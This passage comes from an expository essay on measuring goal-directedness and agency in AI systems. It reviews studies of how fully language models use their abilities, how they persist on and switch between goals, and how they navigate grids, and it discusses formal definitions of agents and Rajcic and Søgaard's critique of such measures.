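| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the lower one as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Build those towers, with random errors and distracting text along the way | The same, and building a given arrangement |
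| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All of the above |

To find R\* for the first task, they asked each model to do nothing but estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17. If the simulated builder averaged 16.8 and the model itself averaged 16.5, the model's score would be 1.5 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.83. (The last two heights are only illustrative.)

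The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each one 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information, but the difference was too small to be certain.

The clearest result was that every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once. Three of the readings were above 10 cm, which is taller than any block could be. The model wrote that it should probably take more readings, went ahead without them, and built a poor pair of towers.

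High ability did not guarantee a high score. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

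Long conversations could have caused some of these failures, so the researchers also led the Gemini models through the smaller tasks one by one within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organize the work themselves, so length did not fully explain the failures.

It is less clear that the models were unwilling to make an effort. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to keep their answers short, so a model could score low on the goal in the prompt because it was pursuing another goal. Their method also assumes that a model does its best on the small tasks. If it takes too few readings on those tasks too, the researchers will underestimate its ability and score it too high.

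### Tests published in 2026

Later tests examined persistence over longer tasks. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) asked agents to collect a set number of items from a software repository, and counted only distinct items that an external checker had accepted. It tested two systems that combine a model with tools: Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, and Codex CLI running GPT-5.4. Both completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but only three out of nine in each condition when 100 were required. The drop may reflect a lack of persistence, since finding the last 50 items shouldn't require new search skills, or a lack of ability to keep an accurate count over a long task. This result alone doesn't show which.

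An agent can also persist too much. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (March 2026) includes a test in which players can drop their current goal when a better one is available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and never more than once in a run. People completed about 38.6 goals on average, Gemini 2.5 Pro 39.0 and GPT-5 36.7. Refusing to switch shows commitment to the current goal but may be a poor way to complete as many goals as possible, so whether it counts as goal-directed depends on which goal we have in mind.

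In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (February 2026) tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, and also examined its internals. They had the model move through grids towards a goal square. It chose a best possible move 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as usually going right.

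The model was easier to distract with a useless key. It succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door on its way, but when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its prompt.

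They also used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. The maps showed the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, but were less accurate about the walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model made some mistakes because its map was wrong, not because it wasn't pursuing the goal.

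The evidence for this is still limited, since some mistakes will look correct on any inaccurate map. In nearly every condition, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one. The researchers could change its moves by replacing activations only if they altered all the layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, researchers could redirect the agent by editing its plan in a single layer.

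### Agents, devices and frozen policies

Two other definitions ask whether a system is an agent at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for its behaviour. One treats it as a device, which follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The other treats it as an agent, which usually does what best serves some objective. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

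P(agent) = P(behaviour, if agent) ÷ [P(behaviour, if agent) + P(behaviour, if device)].

A falling stone is best described as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near 20 °C" are about equally simple. The network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than the enormous list of numbers that makes up its weights.

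Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a marker moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. The devices could respond only to the square in front of them and the direction of their last move, and each agent tried to reach one of the balloons. Suppose the marker moves five squares right across open floor, then turns and moves five squares up to a balloon. Nothing a device can detect would trigger that turn, because the square ahead looks the same as the ones before it. The formulas give a probability of over 90% that the marker is an agent. If the marker instead follows the walls without approaching any balloon, the device explanation fits better.

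*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock can block a pipe very well, but only because it happens to be the right size. The method also provides little evidence about a system that makes a single choice between two options, because no description of the choice is much shorter than the choice itself. The paper proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

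The main example is another mouse, which starts between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time, choosing left gives it the better chance. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and starts choosing left is an agent, and an experimenter can find this out by changing the ice.

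This test also gives sensible answers in the cases that were a problem for counterfactual differences. Filan's liver would keep working the same way if he started to earn money by being ill. If the rules of Go changed so that the side with less territory won, though, Filan would choose different moves once he knew, whether or not a stronger player was waiting behind his chair.

The answers depend on whether the system includes the process that created it. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, a thermostat that was already installed would not adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so they count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, a policy that stops learning after training is generally not an agent, while the training process is. This seems to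 exclude AlphaGo's move-suggesting network, which Orseau and colleagues describe as an agent.

A language model falls between these cases. Its weights stay fixed while people use it, but it may still swap its moves if it reads in its prompt that the left and right controls have been swapped. An experimenter could test this by swapping the controls with and without telling the model. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a model that adapted when told would be an agent for that task, even though the same weights without that information would not be.

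### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Okasha had a similar suspicion about goals in biology. However, Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern particular measures, mainly the one by MacDermott and colleagues.

Some of the objections involve goals beyond a system's reach. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that searches for cheese does no better than one that wanders at random. A stone can't move towards cheese. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole that pulls in the mouse whichever way it turns, every choice leads to the same result. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that in such cases random behaviour is also optimal, so the definition would count any system as directed towards anything it can't affect.

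This misreads the score, which is 0 in all three cases. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this for the maze without cheese, but point out that no behaviour could score above 0 there. Defenders can answer that this maze provides no evidence either way, and that we should put cheese in it to find out whether a mouse wants cheese. Such cases are harder for Everitt and colleagues' measure. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that it might handle them by taking ability into account, but if random choice does as well as the system's best effort, the formula divides zero by zero.

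The objection that goals have no definite level of detail is harder to answer. A mouse heading for cheese might want this piece or any piece, now or later, or might just want to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win within an hour. As with the cat at the mousehole, further tests can separate some of these possibilities but never all. Defenders can reply that the same is true of most scientific hypotheses. But the ambiguity matters when predicting what a language model will do in a situation unlike any of the tests.

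The score also depends on what the observer records. Suppose the mouse with a poor nose always follows the smell, but the smell comes from the cheese's direction only 60% of the time. An observer who records only where the cheese is gives the mouse a score of 0.03 bits. One who also records where the smell came from can predict every turn and gives it a full bit. Rajcic and Søgaard take this dependence to mean that the score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

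MacDermott and colleagues partly agree, since they say the score measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. But once we have chosen them, the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The two observers of the mouse can both be right, because one measures how reliably it goes to the cheese and the other how reliably it follows the smell. The theory lacks a rule for choosing the variables when we don't already know what the system can perceive.

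Rajcic and Søgaard also object that real agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one sees the other walk away, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice then depends on the other's, and the calculations can grow exponentially. A defender can treat the rival as part of the first mouse's surroundings, which works if the rival's way of responding stays the same, but not if both mice keep learning from each other, as people and AI systems may do.

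Looking inside the system would avoid some of these problems, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can find goals there. Different systems, or even different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. A goal may also depend on the outside world. A mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. To test whether goals can be found inside a system, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained a probe to identify a network's task from its weights. The probe did no better than chance.

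Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but their experiment is too narrow to show this. Sorting points into two groups is a very limited example of a goal, and they admit that their choice of probe may have caused the failure. The probe also had to compare the raw weights of separately trained networks, which can differ greatly even when the networks do the same thing. Reading activations within a single network, as researchers did with the Sokoban player, is easier, but success there doesn't guarantee that the same method will work on a large language model.

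Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch systems interact in realistic simulations, without first assuming that the systems have goals. This could reveal harmful behaviour that nobody had thought to describe as a goal. But the observer would still have to choose what to simulate and which behaviour to record. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that people may later use language models in ways the simulations didn't cover. They would keep the existing measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.
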